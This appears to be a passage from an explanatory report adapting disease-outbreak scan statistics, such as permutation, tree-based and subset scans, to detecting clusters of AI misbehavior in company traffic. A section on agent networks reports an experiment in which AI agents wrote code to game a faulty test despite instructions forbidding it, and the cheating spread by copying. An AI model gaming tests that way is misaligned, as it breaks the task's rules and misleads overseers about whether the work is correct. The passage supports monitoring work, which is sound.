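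Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues (2005), in *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection*, developed a version that needs only case counts. They wanted to monitor emergency-room visits in New York City, where nobody knows exactly how many people would use a given hospital. As in the earlier example of the five census tracts, the expected count comes from the cases themselves:

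expected count = (region's cases in the whole period × all cases on the day) / all cases in the whole period

The same formula works with weeks instead of days. Suppose an AI company has 10,000 cases over ten weeks, 40 of them in one region. If this week has 1,000 cases in total, the region's expected count is 40 × 1,000 / 10,000 = 4. Twelve cases in the region would again be three times the expected number.

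To simulate data without clusters, the computer keeps each case's location and shuffles the dates among the cases. Every region and every day keeps its total, so the shuffling removes only the connection between place and time. Kulldorff and colleagues also shuffle dates only among cases from the same day of the week, because some places have their own weekly patterns. An AI company with many business customers would probably need to do the same.

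Like any comparison of a region with its own past, this scan misses a region that has always been bad. It also misses a rise that affects all regions at once. Kulldorff and colleagues therefore recommend it as a supplement to methods that track the citywide total over time.

The permutation scan assumes that each region's share of all cases normally stays constant. A region whose traffic triples because a new customer arrives will look like a cluster, even if the model's rate of misbehavior there hasn't changed. Kulldorff and colleagues expect scans that use the population at risk to do better when good population data exist. An AI company usually has exact traffic counts, so it needs the permutation scan less than a health department does.

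Kulldorff and colleagues tried the method on a year of emergency-room visits for diarrhea, analyzing them once by patients' homes and once by hospital. They set a threshold at which they expected one false alarm from each analysis, and got eight alarms in total. The strongest covered 17 zip codes in the southern Bronx and northern Manhattan, which had 63 cases over two days when 34.7 were expected. A citywide rise in diarrhea, probably due to rotavirus, began the next day. Kulldorff and colleagues count at most two of the eight alarms as false, but this assumes that every alarm before or during a citywide outbreak was part of that outbreak. The scan also missed several outbreaks in institutions, some because the patients had not gone to an emergency room.

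### Comparing with the total or with a forecast

Kulldorff's 1997 score takes the total number of cases as given. It measures only how unevenly they are distributed. An expectation-based scan instead forecasts each region's count from past data and looks for regions that exceed their forecasts. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events that occur at some average rate, the score is:

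score = c ln(c/E) − (c − E)

Here E is the forecast, and the forecasts need not add up to the actual total. For 12 cases against a forecast of 4, the score is 13.18 − 8 = 5.2, almost the same as before, because the region contains so little of the traffic. Wallenstein and Naus used this formula for brucellosis. Their 19 cases scored 10.9, while only 1% of simulated years without a cluster scored above 5.94.

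The two scores differ when cases rise everywhere at once. Suppose the number of cases doubles in every region, raising the total from an expected 1,000 to 2,000. Kulldorff's method doubles the expected counts too, so every region scores zero. With the expectation-based formula, the region of 400 conversations, which has 8 cases against a forecast of 4, scores only 1.5, but a candidate region containing all the traffic scores 386.

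A company wants this alarm if the rise comes from a new release that made the model worse everywhere, but not if the AI judge has merely become stricter. In the second case, Kulldorff's score is more robust because it cancels out any error that multiplies all expected counts by the same factor.

### Neill's comparison on injected outbreaks

In *An empirical comparison of spatial scan statistics for outbreak detection*, Neill (2009) tested twelve variants of the scan statistic, combining three scores with four ways of forecasting the expected counts, on 12,000 simulated outbreaks. One score was expectation-based and assumed a Gaussian (normal) distribution, which lets the variance of the counts differ from their mean. Neill added the outbreaks to four sets of real data from Allegheny County: emergency-room visits for respiratory problems, and sales of thermometers, fever medicine, and cough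 and cold medicine. Each outbreak lasted a week and grew steadily.

The table gives the average number of days to detection and, in brackets, the share of outbreaks detected, at one false alarm per month. The forecasts in these runs adjusted for season and day of the week, and a missed outbreak counted as seven days to detection.

| Data and zip codes affected | Kulldorff | Expectation-based Poisson | Expectation-based Gaussian |
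|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits, 1–10 | 3.61 (85.1%) | 3.32 (88.5%) | 3.40 (87.9%) |
| Emergency visits, 10–20 | 3.04 (98.3%) | 2.51 (99.6%) | 2.97 (98.8%) |
| Emergency visits, all 88 | 5.74 (40.0%) | 2.55 (100%) | 3.15 (99.7%) |
| Cough and cold sales, 1–10 | 2.06 (99.5%) | 2.57 (99.3%) | 3.06 (96.3%) |
| Cough and cold sales, 10–20 | 2.25 (100%) | 2.58 (99.9%) | 3.03 (99.5%) |
| Cough and cold sales, all 58 | 5.69 (60.8%) | 3.07 (98.7%) | 3.68 (92.4%) |

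Kulldorff's score did badly when the outbreak covered the whole county, as the doubling example suggests. For smaller outbreaks, the differences between the scores were modest and depended on the data. The expectation-based Poisson score did better on emergency visits (about 34 a day), while Kulldorff's did better on sales of cough and cold medicine (about 2,400 a day). Neill recommends the expectation-based score when large outbreaks matter or daily counts are low, and Kulldorff's for small outbreaks in data with high counts.

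Countywide outbreaks also account for most of the gap in Neill's other paper, where the expectation-based Poisson scan took an average of 2.32 days to detect an outbreak and Kulldorff's took 5.46. For small outbreaks alone, the averages were 2.52 and 2.80 days. The same paper tested expected counts calculated as in the permutation scan. Detection with these counts took 5.55 days on average and was slower for every size of outbreak than detection with a simple average of the previous 28 days.

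The rows on small outbreaks are the most relevant to unlabeled clusters of AI misbehavior, because a company that tracks its overall rate will notice a large general rise without a scan. Neill objects that running a second method alongside the scan adds false alarms, so both have to be made less sensitive to keep the total down. The objection is valid, but it probably matters little for a company that would track its overall rate anyway.

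### When cases are not independent

The standard simulations scatter cases independently. Real cases often come in groups, because a disease is contagious, or because one user repeats a request or many users copy the same prompt. Suppose the cases in the running example always come in threes. The region then has 4 groups instead of 12 separate cases, and the expected number of groups is 1.33. The probability of at least this many by chance rises from 0.0009 to almost 0.05, before correcting for the search over many regions.

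Loh and Zhu (2007), in *Accounting for spatial correlation in the scan statistic*, prove that extra variation of this kind makes very high counts more common than the standard model predicts, which leads to more false positives. They also simulated cases in the counties of New Mexico, with underlying rates that varied at random but tended to be similar in nearby counties. If the test had worked properly, 1% of the data sets would have had a p-value below 0.01. With the strongest variation they tried, up to 80% did, and even with the weakest it could be 7%. *Spatial Autoregressive Models for Scan Statistic* (2019) also reports that false positives rise sharply with correlation, in a scan of Gaussian data.

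Alarms can become useless when the scan statistic ignores the usual correlation between neighboring regions. Loh and Zhu scanned French chickenpox data from 117 four-week periods and found a cluster with a p-value of 0.05 or less in 109 of them. After they fitted a model of this correlation and used it to generate the simulated data, only 2 periods remained significant.

Chickenpox is contagious, so it probably was more common at the time in some of the other 107 clusters. With the correction, a cluster has to stand out from the usual patchiness of chickenpox instead of from an even spread. A company monitoring AI traffic similarly has to decide whether a group of users copying the same prompt is part of the normal background or something it wants to hear about.

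Correlation can also come from risk factors that the expected counts leave out. When Loh and Zhu scanned brain cancer in New Mexico without adjusting for age, sex or race, they found a cluster with a p-value of 0.009. The p-value rose to 0.25 when their simulations included correlation. Kulldorff and colleagues had earlier adjusted for all three factors, and their strongest cluster had a p-value of 0.07. It is better to include known risk factors in the expected counts. Loh and Zhu's correction can help with unknown ones, but it needs an estimate of how far the correlation extends. In their simulations this estimate was imprecise, and the corrected test still gave somewhat too many false positives.

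### When the expected counts are wrong

A modest error in the expected count can create or remove a high score. If the 400 conversations in the running example are twice as difficult as average and the correct expected count is 8, the score for 12 cases falls from 5.2 to 0.9. The simulations use the same expected counts, so they can't correct this error, and simulating more weeks would only make the estimate of the wrong p-value more precise.

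An expected count that is right on average can still produce false clusters if it is based on too little data. Kulldorff and colleagues tried using each zip code's count from seven days earlier as its expected count for today. The scan then found at least one "statistically significant" cluster on each of 365 days, because it ignored the random variation in the earlier counts. Averaging over several weeks reduces the problem, but a long average can be out of date.

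Gaps in the data cause false alarms too. When Kulldorff and colleagues first ran the permutation scan in New York, missing or incomplete hospital records produced several highly significant clusters. They then removed the affected hospitals or days before scanning. An AI company would have the same problem if one product's logs failed for a week, since that product's share of cases would appear to jump when the logs returned.

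Neill measured how much such problems distort p-values by running the scans on the original data, without added outbreaks. If the p-values were accurate, about 5% of days would have had one below 0.05. With Kulldorff's score, about 5% of days did for emergency visits, but between 28% and 57% did for cough and cold medicine, depending on the forecasting method. Some of those days may have had real local surges in sales, but it is unlikely that so many did.

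Neill sets the threshold from past data instead of simulations. The company or health department records the highest score of each past day and chooses a level that these scores rarely exceeded. With Kulldorff's score and a 28-day average, the level that gave one false alarm per month was 7.3 for emergency visits and 25.0 for cough and cold medicine, so a threshold from one type of data can be badly wrong for another. In Neill's tests, this approach detected outbreaks at least as quickly as thresholds from the standard simulations in nearly all cases, and it needed far less computing.

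Neill recommends at least a year of history, to cover holidays and seasons. AI companies replace their models more often than that, and an old model's scores may not predict a new model's scores well. Ten weeks of history are too few to estimate the score that chance alone would exceed in one week out of twenty, so a company would still need simulations soon after a release. The history may also contain clusters that nobody noticed at the time, which would raise the threshold and make similar clusters harder to find.

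## What makes conversations or users close to each other

A scan can widen a circle on a map because some places are nearer than others. Conversations have no location, so a company has to decide what counts as close, and that decision determines which clusters a scan can find. The table compares four options. A window is the set of conversations or users that the scan treats as one candidate region.

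| Measure of closeness | What a window contains | Failures it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between embeddings | A conversation and the ones most similar to it | Those with a trigger that the embedding doesn't capture |
| Tree of topics | A topic and all its subtopics | Those spread thinly over distant topics |
| Network of users or agents | A user or agent and those linked to it | Those that affect unconnected users |
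| Time since a model update | All traffic in some period after the update | Older faults, and new ones too rare to raise the total |

### Salmonella types as a space

Disease scans don't always use geography either. Salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning, has more than 2,500 types, or serotypes. If shops all over New York sell a contaminated food, the patients may live far apart but share a serotype. *Prospective Spatio-Temporal and Temporal Cluster Detection by Salmonella Serotype* (Levin-Rector and colleagues, 2016) describes daily scans that the city's health department began in May 2015. To find citywide clusters, the department replaces each patient's location with arbitrary coordinates for the serotype, then scans for serotypes that have become more common than the season explains. Four weeks of time-only scans found five clusters.

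Because the coordinates are arbitrary, two related serotypes are no closer to each other than two unrelated ones. A company that scans a flat list of topics has the same problem, and can miss a fault that slightly raises the rate in each of several related topics.

### The tree-based scan statistic

A tree adds the missing relationships. *A tree-based scan statistic for database disease surveillance* (Kulldorff, Fang and Walsh, 2003) introduced the method and used it to search a tree of occupations for links to deaths from silicosis, a lung disease. Researchers first applied it to drug safety in 2013. *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 studies, 26 of which looked for side effects of particular drugs or vaccines.

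In drug safety, the tree is a classification of diagnoses. Each leaf is a specific diagnosis, and each branch is a group of related ones. In *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data*, for example, one leaf is paralytic ileus, in which the bowel stops moving, and one branch is all diseases of the digestive system. The scan treats every leaf and branch as a candidate region and tests the highest score in the usual way. The formula in *Comparison of Data Mining Methods* differs from Kulldorff's score for circles only by a constant, so both rank the candidate regions the same way.

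Branches help when the same problem appears under several names. *TreeScan Basics*, a guide from the Sentinel Initiative, the US drug-safety monitoring program, gives the example of one doctor recording a child's seizure as "convulsions" and another as "febrile convulsions". Suppose three related topics in AI traffic each have 8 cases where 4 were expected, out of 1,000 cases in total. Each topic alone scores only 1.6, but the branch that contains them has 24 cases where 12 were expected and scores 4.7.

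New York now also scans a tree of Salmonella types. *Applying prospective tree-temporal scan statistics to genomic surveillance data* (Greene, Latash and colleagues, 2025) describes a tree that starts with the serotype and divides each serotype by a genetic code of up to six digits. Samples that share more digits are more alike. Every week, the scan checked every part of the tree over every recent period of 1 to 90 days. In a year it found 17 clusters, two of which were data errors caused by repeat samples from one patient. The other 15 were worth investigating, though seven of them remained unsolved. One cluster of seven cases was too genetically varied to meet the usual fixed definitions of an outbreak, but it contained three groups of more closely related samples, two of which were part of multistate investigations.

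The tree has two weaknesses that would carry over to AI topics. First, it does not account for the distance between branches. Outbreaks linked to reptiles or backyard poultry often involve several serotypes, which may share only the root of the tree. Flattery in answers to both medical and legal questions could be just as scattered in a tree of topics.

Second, the scan can't find a new type until somebody has named it. Greene and colleagues' similar scans for COVID variants detected BQ.1 only after the naming software had been updated to recognize it. By then the variant had been in the city for more than a month. A new kind of request would also have no branch of its own at first.

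Sentinel requires users to specify the tree before they collect the data, but Clio builds its topic tree from the conversations. Clio's approach is probably safe for a scan as long as the AI judge's flags don't affect how the tree is built.

### Distance between embeddings

Embeddings don't require a list of topics, so a window can form around a kind of request that nobody has named. But text embeddings often reflect the subject of a conversation more than its wording. Suppose the 400 conversations in the running example all contain the phrase "just say yes or no" and are spread evenly over 20 topics of 5,000 conversations each. Each topic then gains 0.4 extra cases on top of an expected 50, so no window will stand out if the embedding groups conversations by topic.

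Some evidence suggests that failures cut across subjects. Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, took 1,253 benchmark tasks that at least one leading model had failed and grouped them mainly by which of 18 models failed each one. About 87% of the groups mixed tasks from different benchmarks, such as science questions and math problems. When Saban grouped the tasks by their text alone, only 40% of the groups mixed benchmarks, and 45% of the tasks did not fit into any group. However, more than half of the pass/fail results were missing, and Saban filled the gaps with each model's average, so some groups may be artifacts.

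A second test by Saban used 363 tasks set in conversations of different lengths. The largest group had 162 tasks, and all five models failed them. These tasks tested many different skills, but most came after a long conversation. Grouping the conversations by number of turns would have put most of these failures together, whereas a topic tree would have scattered them.

A company with one model can't group its conversations by which other models fail, but it can include its own model's behavior in the embedding. *AIA²* (2026) combines an embedding of the input with the model's predictions, because the input alone doesn't show how the model behaved, and grouping by predictions alone would mix unrelated inputs. A chatbot company could embed the reply as well as the request. For an agent, it could embed a summary of each action, as the monitoring tool Hodoscope does.

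If the measure of closeness includes the reply, conversations with invented citations will lie close together partly because of those citations. A region full of them shows a kind of misbehavior, but not which requests or users are at higher risk. To find that out, the company has to define its regions without using the reply.

Distances also become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. If each point's coordinates are independent random numbers from a normal distribution, the standard deviation of the distance between two points is 52% of the average distance in two dimensions. In 30 dimensions it is 13%, and in 768, a common size for an embedding, it is less than 3%. With that little variation, a point's nearest neighbors are hardly nearer than the rest. Real embeddings are not random, so the problem is milder, but a window of the 400 nearest conversations may still include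 many that have little in common. Saban compresses the data to 30 dimensions before grouping. Compression can help, but it may discard the detail that triggers a failure.

### The Spotlight method

Instead of using a separate embedding, the Spotlight searches the model's own internal representation. d'Eon and colleagues took the numbers in the model's final hidden layer, the last stage before its answer, and looked for a region of high loss. Loss measures how wrong an answer is. The method gives each input a weight that falls with its distance from the center of the spotlight:

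weight = max(1 − τ × distance², 0)

A larger τ makes the spotlight narrower. The method chooses τ and the center to maximize the weighted average loss, but the weights must add up to at least a chosen minimum. Without this limit, the spotlight could shrink to a single bad answer. The search starts with a spotlight that covers all the data and gradually narrows it. To find another weak spot, the method reduces the loss of the inputs in the spotlights it has already found and searches again.

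In the 2021 tests, the Spotlight found weak spots besides the side views and Spanish reviews described earlier, including photographs of young children, long reviews of novels, and highly rated dramas reviewed by people who had rated few films. On three of four data sets, the first spotlight had a higher average loss than any group from a standard clustering method. On the fourth, the Amazon reviews, two smaller groups had a higher loss. Results on chest X-rays and on questions about Wikipedia articles were more ambiguous. For example, some of the X-rays it found had the letter R at the side, but these were also easy to spot from the worst individual errors.

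Unlike a scan statistic, the Spotlight doesn't test its result against chance. It will return a region of high loss even if the errors are scattered at random. A company could add such a test by repeating the search 999 times, shuffling the losses among the inputs each time. Each search took d'Eon and colleagues less than a minute on one graphics processor, so this would take under 17 hours.

The minimum size is a bigger obstacle to finding small clusters. d'Eon and colleagues tried sizes from 0.1% to 10% of the data. They saw no common theme in the smallest clusters, so they settled on 2% for images and 5% for other data. The region in the running example is only 0.4% of the traffic. A 2% window around it would contain 2,000 conversations. If cases occurred at the usual rate outside the region, the window would contain 28 cases, compared with an expected 20. The ratio of actual to expected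 cases would fall from 3 in the region to 1.4 in the window.

The Spotlight also depends on what the model represents. If an image classifier has learned to tell land birds from water birds by their backgrounds, its final layer may contain little about the birds themselves, so a search there could miss a fault that affects one type of bird. And ordinary conversations have no correct answer from which to calculate a loss, so a company would have to use its AI judge's flags or severity scores instead.

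### What later work found

*Domino* (2022) replaced the model's internal representation with a separate embedding that covers both images and text, and reported better results than earlier methods. *CB-SLICE* (2026) also did better than the Spotlight at recovering known groups of errors in image classifiers. The paper suggests that the Spotlight's reliance on high loss does too little to separate different kinds of failure.

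These comparisons used groups that researchers already knew about. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such methods help people discover where a model fails. The researchers showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs on which an object-detection model did badly. The groups came from Domino, from a similar method called PlaneSpot, or from a random sample of the model's errors. The students described each group, and the researchers measured the model's accuracy on new photographs that fitted the description. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than usual.

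By this standard, 73% of the descriptions based on Domino's groups were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors. Only Domino's advantage over the random errors was statistically significant. Johnson and colleagues did not test the Spotlight.

A group with an obvious theme was no more likely to be a real weak spot. When a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs shown, it was correct 60% of the time, about the same as for all groups from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the methods pick out the errors within a theme and leave out the successes. For example, a group of missed stop signs in snow is little evidence that snow is a problem if the model recognized most other snowy signs. This also weakens the case for the Spotlight, because d'Eon and colleagues judged its results partly by whether the inputs had something in common.

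In their work on error slices, Zhang and colleagues let a person check whether selected errors belong together. In a test on toxic comments, this approach identified several groups with competitive accuracy using 2% to 10% of the available labels. But people had defined those groups in advance, so the test doesn't show that the approach would find unknown groups.

### Networks of users and agents

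In a network, a window can be an agent and every other agent within a certain number of links. A link might mean that two agents exchange messages or read each other's code. New York's health department uses networks to keep clusters from extending across water. Levin-Rector and colleagues recommend linking neighboring census tracts unless a barrier such as a river separates them.

Misbehavior can spread along such links. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) built 12 networks of 256 AI agents and gave them programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade code written just to pass the tests. Each agent could see what six neighbors had submitted in the previous round. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code.

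On the first problem, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat. Three rounds later, 30% cheated in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% in networks where they posted warnings. Overall, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of agents with none.

The effect depends on the task and the model. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All the network experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. In a separate experiment without a network, Claude Opus 5.5 saw 84 times that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, and each time it reported the faulty test.

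Copying breaks the standard simulations' assumption that cases are independent. At a rate of 44%, one cheat would lead to two or three more among six neighbors. The real number is probably lower, because some of the agents behind the 44% had several cheating neighbors. But even one or two copies per cheat would make cases come in groups and cause too many alarms, as contagion does in disease scans.

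Cheating really is more common in the region behind such an alarm, but it may have started there by chance and spread by copying. An engineer who looked there for a faulty tool or a bad instruction might then find nothing. Timing can help distinguish the two explanations, because a shared cause can affect many agents at once, while copying spreads from neighbor to neighbor.

One remedy is to count a chain of copied cheats as one case, as New York does with infections in a household. Sentinel counts only a person's first diagnosis of a given kind within a set period, partly to keep events independent. A company can group copied cheats this way only if it records which agents saw whose work. It should still track the length of each chain to see how far the cheating has spread.

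The structure of the network also affects what a window can show. In half of the experiment, Vaid arranged the agents in a grid, where an agent's neighbors were also neighbors of each other. A window extending three links from one agent contained 37 agents. In the other half, Vaid shuffled the links, and the same window could contain up to 187 of the 256 agents. Cheating reached 34% of agents in the shuffled networks and 26% in the grids, but the experiment was too small to establish a difference. In a shuffled network, cheating can quickly spread so widely that no local cluster is left to find.

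### Time since a model update

Vaccine researchers often look for clusters of side effects by time since vaccination instead of calendar date. Li and colleagues found that 11 of 16 studies of vaccine side effects searched across both a tree of diagnoses and time since vaccination. These studies compared the same people's risk in different periods after vaccination. An AI company could similarly scan every topic for clusters of misbehavior in the first day, three days or week after a model update.

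The comparison with vaccines is imperfect because people get vaccinated on different dates, while a model update usually reaches all users at once. A holiday or flu season falls at a different time relative to each person's vaccination, but anything else that changed on the day of an update can look like an effect of the update. A gradual rollout makes it easier to separate the update's effects from those of other changes.

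New users of a drug also tend to get more diagnoses of all kinds in the first two weeks, usually for conditions they already had. According to Sentinel, one version of the scan adjusts for this general rise, but not for an unusually strong rise in a single diagnosis. AI users may similarly make more difficult requests when a new model comes out. A similar adjustment would help, but it would also hide an update that made the model worse at everything.

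Time alone is a poor way to find small clusters, because all the week's traffic falls into the same window. Combining time with topics or embeddings solves this problem.

### Window size and shape

Redrawing a boundary can change the result even if the cases stay the same. The region of 400 conversations, with 12 cases against an expected 4, scores 5.2. Expanding it to include 200 ordinary conversations with 2 cases lowers the score to 3.9. Splitting it in half leaves each half with 6 cases against an expected 2 and a score of only 2.6. Levin-Rector and colleagues recommend starting from small geographic units so that the scan can assemble regions of many sizes. For AI traffic, this means building windows from single conversations rather than from broad topics.

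Circular windows are weak at finding long, narrow clusters, such as cases along a river. More flexible windows can follow such shapes, but they can also join unrelated places with high rates into what Levin-Rector and colleagues call "spindly, octopus-like clusters". A window allowed to take any shape could collect all 1,000 flagged conversations and nothing else. It would score 4,605, but so would the best window in every simulated week, so the test could never detect anything. Levin-Rector and colleagues report that circles also detect clusters of other shapes very well, sometimes better than flexible windows do.

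Knowing the cause of a problem can help set how large an area to search for clusters. When New York searched for Zika infections acquired in the city, it limited its search circles to a radius of 1 km, based on how far the mosquitoes usually fly. AI companies rarely have similar knowledge to set a limit for a fault they haven't identified.

### Choosing the space before seeing the cases

An analyst who tries several embeddings and reports the one with the most striking cluster is choosing the method after seeing the results. Levin-Rector and colleagues warn against the same mistake with window size. Repeating a scan with a different maximum size makes its p-values inaccurate because the analyst has had an extra chance to find a cluster. Limiting only the size of the clusters that the software reports does not cause this problem.

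Repantis and colleagues require auditors to fix the rule that defines the groups before looking at the errors. Any errors that help suggest a group must come from separate examples. Saban's groups would not meet this requirement if someone used them to search for high failure rates, because the failures helped define the space. Small technical differences can also change the groups. When Saban repeated the grouping, the result was 23 groups instead of 25, which Saban attributes to random variation in the software.

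A company can use more than one embedding. It can scan the same week in three embeddings, keep the highest score across all three, and do the same in every simulated week so that the ranking accounts for the wider search. The extra embeddings also tend to raise the highest scores in the simulated weeks, so each one makes it slightly harder to detect a cluster that the first embedding would have found.

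## Searching all subgroups defined by combinations of attributes

An AI company usually records attributes of each conversation, such as its language, length, tools used and time of day. If a fault affects only long Portuguese conversations in which the model searched a file, these attributes are enough to describe the cluster, and the company doesn't need an embedding to find it. But nobody knows in advance which combination matters, so a subset scan searches through the combinations and scores each subgroup as if it were a region on a map.

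Epidemiologists have used the same idea for outbreaks that affect only some kinds of people. *Fast Multidimensional Subset Scan for Outbreak Detection and Characterization* (Neill and Kumar, 2013) presents a scan that detects an outbreak and identifies the characteristics of the people affected.

### Why the number of subgroups explodes

Suppose a company records 20 languages, 5 length bands, 10 tools and 6 periods of the day. If, for each attribute, a subgroup can include either one value or all values, there are 21 × 6 × 11 × 7 = 9,702 subgroups, and a computer can easily check every one.

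But a fault might affect Portuguese, Spanish and Italian together, with an excess in each language too small to stand out alone. To find it, the search has to allow any selection of languages. An attribute with n values has 2ⁿ − 1 selections, and multiplying these numbers across the four attributes gives about 2.1 trillion subgroups. A fifth attribute with only five values would raise the total to about 65 trillion.

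### The fast subset scan

Neill (2012) proved in *Fast subset scan for spatial pattern detection* that a search over one attribute can skip almost all the selections of values. The method sorts the values by their ratio of observed to expected cases, then tests the top value, the top two, the top three and so on. The highest-scoring selection is always one of these.

The table shows the method applied to four languages. The score is again the expectation-based Poisson score, C ln(C/B) + B − C, where C is the number of cases in the selection and B is the number expected.

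| Language added | Observed / expected | Ratio | C so far | B so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 6 / 3 | 2.00 | 6 | 3 | 1.16 |
| Spanish | 9 / 5 | 1.80 | 15 | 8 | 2.43 |
| German | 3 / 3 | 1.00 | 18 | 11 | 1.86 |
| Danish | 1 / 4 | 0.25 | 19 | 15 | 0.49 |

The best selection is Portuguese and Spanish, with a score of about 2.43. Finding it took 4 evaluations, although there are 15 possible selections.

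To see why this works, suppose the best selection contained German but not Spanish, which has a higher ratio of cases to expected cases. The company could either remove German or add Spanish. Neill considers a weighted average of these two changes that leaves the expected count unchanged. Because Spanish has the higher ratio, this average has at least as many cases as the original selection, so it scores at least as high. The score is also a convex function, so the average can't score higher than the better of the two changes. At least one change therefore scores at least as high as the original. Repeating the argument leads to a selection that contains only the top few languages by ratio.

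The fast subset scan saves far more time on longer lists. Neill used it on daily emergency-room visits in 97 zip codes, which have 2⁹⁷ subsets. The scan took about 0.04 seconds for one day of data, while checking every subset would have taken more than 10²⁰ years.

The shortcut saves computing time, but the search still has as many chances to find something by luck. Suppose 1,000 cases are expected across 20 languages, 50 in each, and no language has a raised rate. By a rough calculation, the highest-scoring selection of languages would still score between 4 and 5 on average. The region of 400 conversations in the running example scored 5.2, so a similar score from this search would be very weak evidence of a real cluster.

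### When the shortcut is exact

For a single attribute, the shortcut is exact with Kulldorff's score and with the expectation-based Poisson and Gaussian scores. It stays exact when the search covers several recent periods, because the company can sort the languages separately for each period and keep the best result.

For map data, Neill runs the shortcut within each location's neighborhood, so a cluster can have an irregular shape without spreading across the whole county. This method detected simulated outbreaks about two days sooner than existing methods. For AI traffic, the scan should sort groups with a reasonable number of cases, such as languages or narrow topics. If it sorted single conversations, it could just collect the flagged ones.

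The guarantee may not hold when clusters must meet extra conditions. Suppose a cluster has to be connected, and two places with many cases are connected only through a third place with no cases. The best connected cluster may include all three, but sorting puts the third place last, so the search may never test that combination.

A penalty for size can cause a similar problem. In the table, Spanish alone would score 1.29, more than Portuguese alone, even though Spanish has the lower ratio. If 1.2 points were deducted for each selected language, Spanish alone would be the best selection, and the shortcut would never test it. Speakman, Somanchi and colleagues (2015) developed a version that remains exact when each item has its own penalty, in *Penalized Fast Subset Scanning*.

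With several attributes, the search is usually approximate, as the bias scan shows.

### Bias scan

*Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (Zhang and Neill, 2017) extended the fast subset scan to check predictions. Its bias scan takes a classifier that gives each person a probability of some outcome, such as defaulting on a loan, and looks for the subgroup in which these probabilities are most clearly too low or too high.

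The score compares two explanations of the data. Either the probabilities are right for everyone, or the true odds in one subgroup are q times the predicted odds. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is:

score = the maximum over q of [ln(q) × number of cases − sum of ln(1 − p + qp)]

The number of cases and the sum both cover only the subgroup. To look for underestimated risk, the scan allows only q above 1.

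The same scan can look for a raised rate of any yes/no event. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (Menghani, McFowland and Neill, 2023) uses it to find subgroups with many false positives by setting every p to the average false positive rate. An AI company could do the same with its judge's flags. In the running example, p is 1% for every conversation, and 12 of the 400 conversations in the region are cases. The best q is about 3.06, and the score is 13.43 − 8.16 = 5.3, close to Kulldorff's 5.2. The company could also use a different p for each conversation, to allow for subjects that are harder for the model.

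To search several attributes, the scan starts from a random subgroup and improves one attribute at a time. For example, it holds the current lengths, tools and times fixed, allows all languages again, and finds the best selection of languages. It then does the same for another attribute, and stops when a full round no longer raises the score. Each step is guaranteed to find the best selection for one attribute given the others, but the final subgroup may not be the best overall. In this made-up example, every cell has an expected count of 4.

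| Observed cases | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 2 | 10 |
| Danish | 9 | 2 |

All the traffic together has a Poisson score of 1.35, and removing either language or either time of day lowers it. A search that starts from all the traffic therefore stops there and misses Portuguese conversations at night, which score 3.16. A search that starts from all night conversations finds them. Users of the scan therefore run it from many random starting points, which makes a miss less likely but doesn't rule it out.

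Zhang and Neill test significance with a parametric bootstrap, which works like the Monte Carlo test for maps but simulates outcomes from the classifier's predicted probabilities. The p-value accounts for the search over trillions of subgroups as long as the searches of the real and simulated data are equally thorough.

The scan can also subtract a penalty for complexity, which grows with the number of values selected for an attribute. An attribute adds no penalty if the subgroup includes only one of its values or all of them. Without this penalty, the highest-scoring subgroup may include an arbitrary mix of values that happened to have a few extra cases.

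### Weak signals spread over several subgroups

Zhang and Neill compared the bias scan with lasso regression, which considers many combinations of attributes and keeps only the most useful ones. In simulated data with four attributes with six values each, they multiplied the odds of the outcome by about 4.5 for 100 records. They set both methods to give a false alarm in 5% of data sets without such a change.

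The lasso did better than the bias scan when all 100 records shared one combination of two or three values. When Zhang and Neill spread the records over several related combinations, the bias scan detected the change about 60% of the time and the lasso about 25%. With eight related combinations of three values, the bias scan found about 75% of the affected records, and about 80% of the records it selected were affected. The lasso found 35% of the affected records, and 45% of the records it selected were affected.

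The bias scan is therefore most useful for faults that affect several similar values, such as three related languages. For a fault confined to one language and one tool, searching only the 9,702 simple combinations may be better, because the larger search produces higher scores by chance.

### What the bias scan found in recidivism data

Zhang and Neill also scanned data on 6,172 people with scores from COMPAS, a US tool that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. They converted the scores into probabilities and compared them with whether each person reoffended within two years. They then included the number of earlier offenses in the prediction and scanned again.

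| Scan | Subgroup | People | Predicted rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | More than 5 earlier offenses | 1,215 | 60% | 72% |
| First | No earlier offenses | 2,085 | 38% | 29% |
| Second | Men under 25 | 1,101 | 50% | 60% |
| Second | Women charged with misdemeanors, with a score of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10 | 202 | 38% | 21% |

The p-value was below 0.005 for the young men and 0.035 for the women. Without the complexity penalty, the definitions of these two subgroups used four and five attributes instead of two and three, and their scores were only slightly higher.

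The women's subgroup is still strangely defined, since it is hard to think of a reason why COMPAS would overestimate the risk at scores of 2, 3 and 6 but not at 4 and 5. COMPAS may overestimate the risk for women with minor charges in general, and the list of scores may partly reflect chance. In several data sets, Zhang and Neill repeated the comparison on records they had held back from the search. The errors in the significant subgroups went in the same direction but were smaller.

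The procedure of scanning, correcting the prediction and scanning again would also suit AI traffic. Once a company knows that long conversations have more cases, it can include length in the expected counts and look for clusters that length doesn't explain.

*Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models* (Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, the bias scan's probability of detecting a biased subgroup approaches 100% as the data grow. The proof assumes that the scan finds the highest score over all subgroups, which the practical search may not do. It also covers only "rectangular" subgroups, made by selecting values of each attribute separately. Portuguese at night and Danish by day together do not form such a subgroup, so the scan could return only one of them, or a larger subgroup that contains both.

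### Conditional Bias Scan

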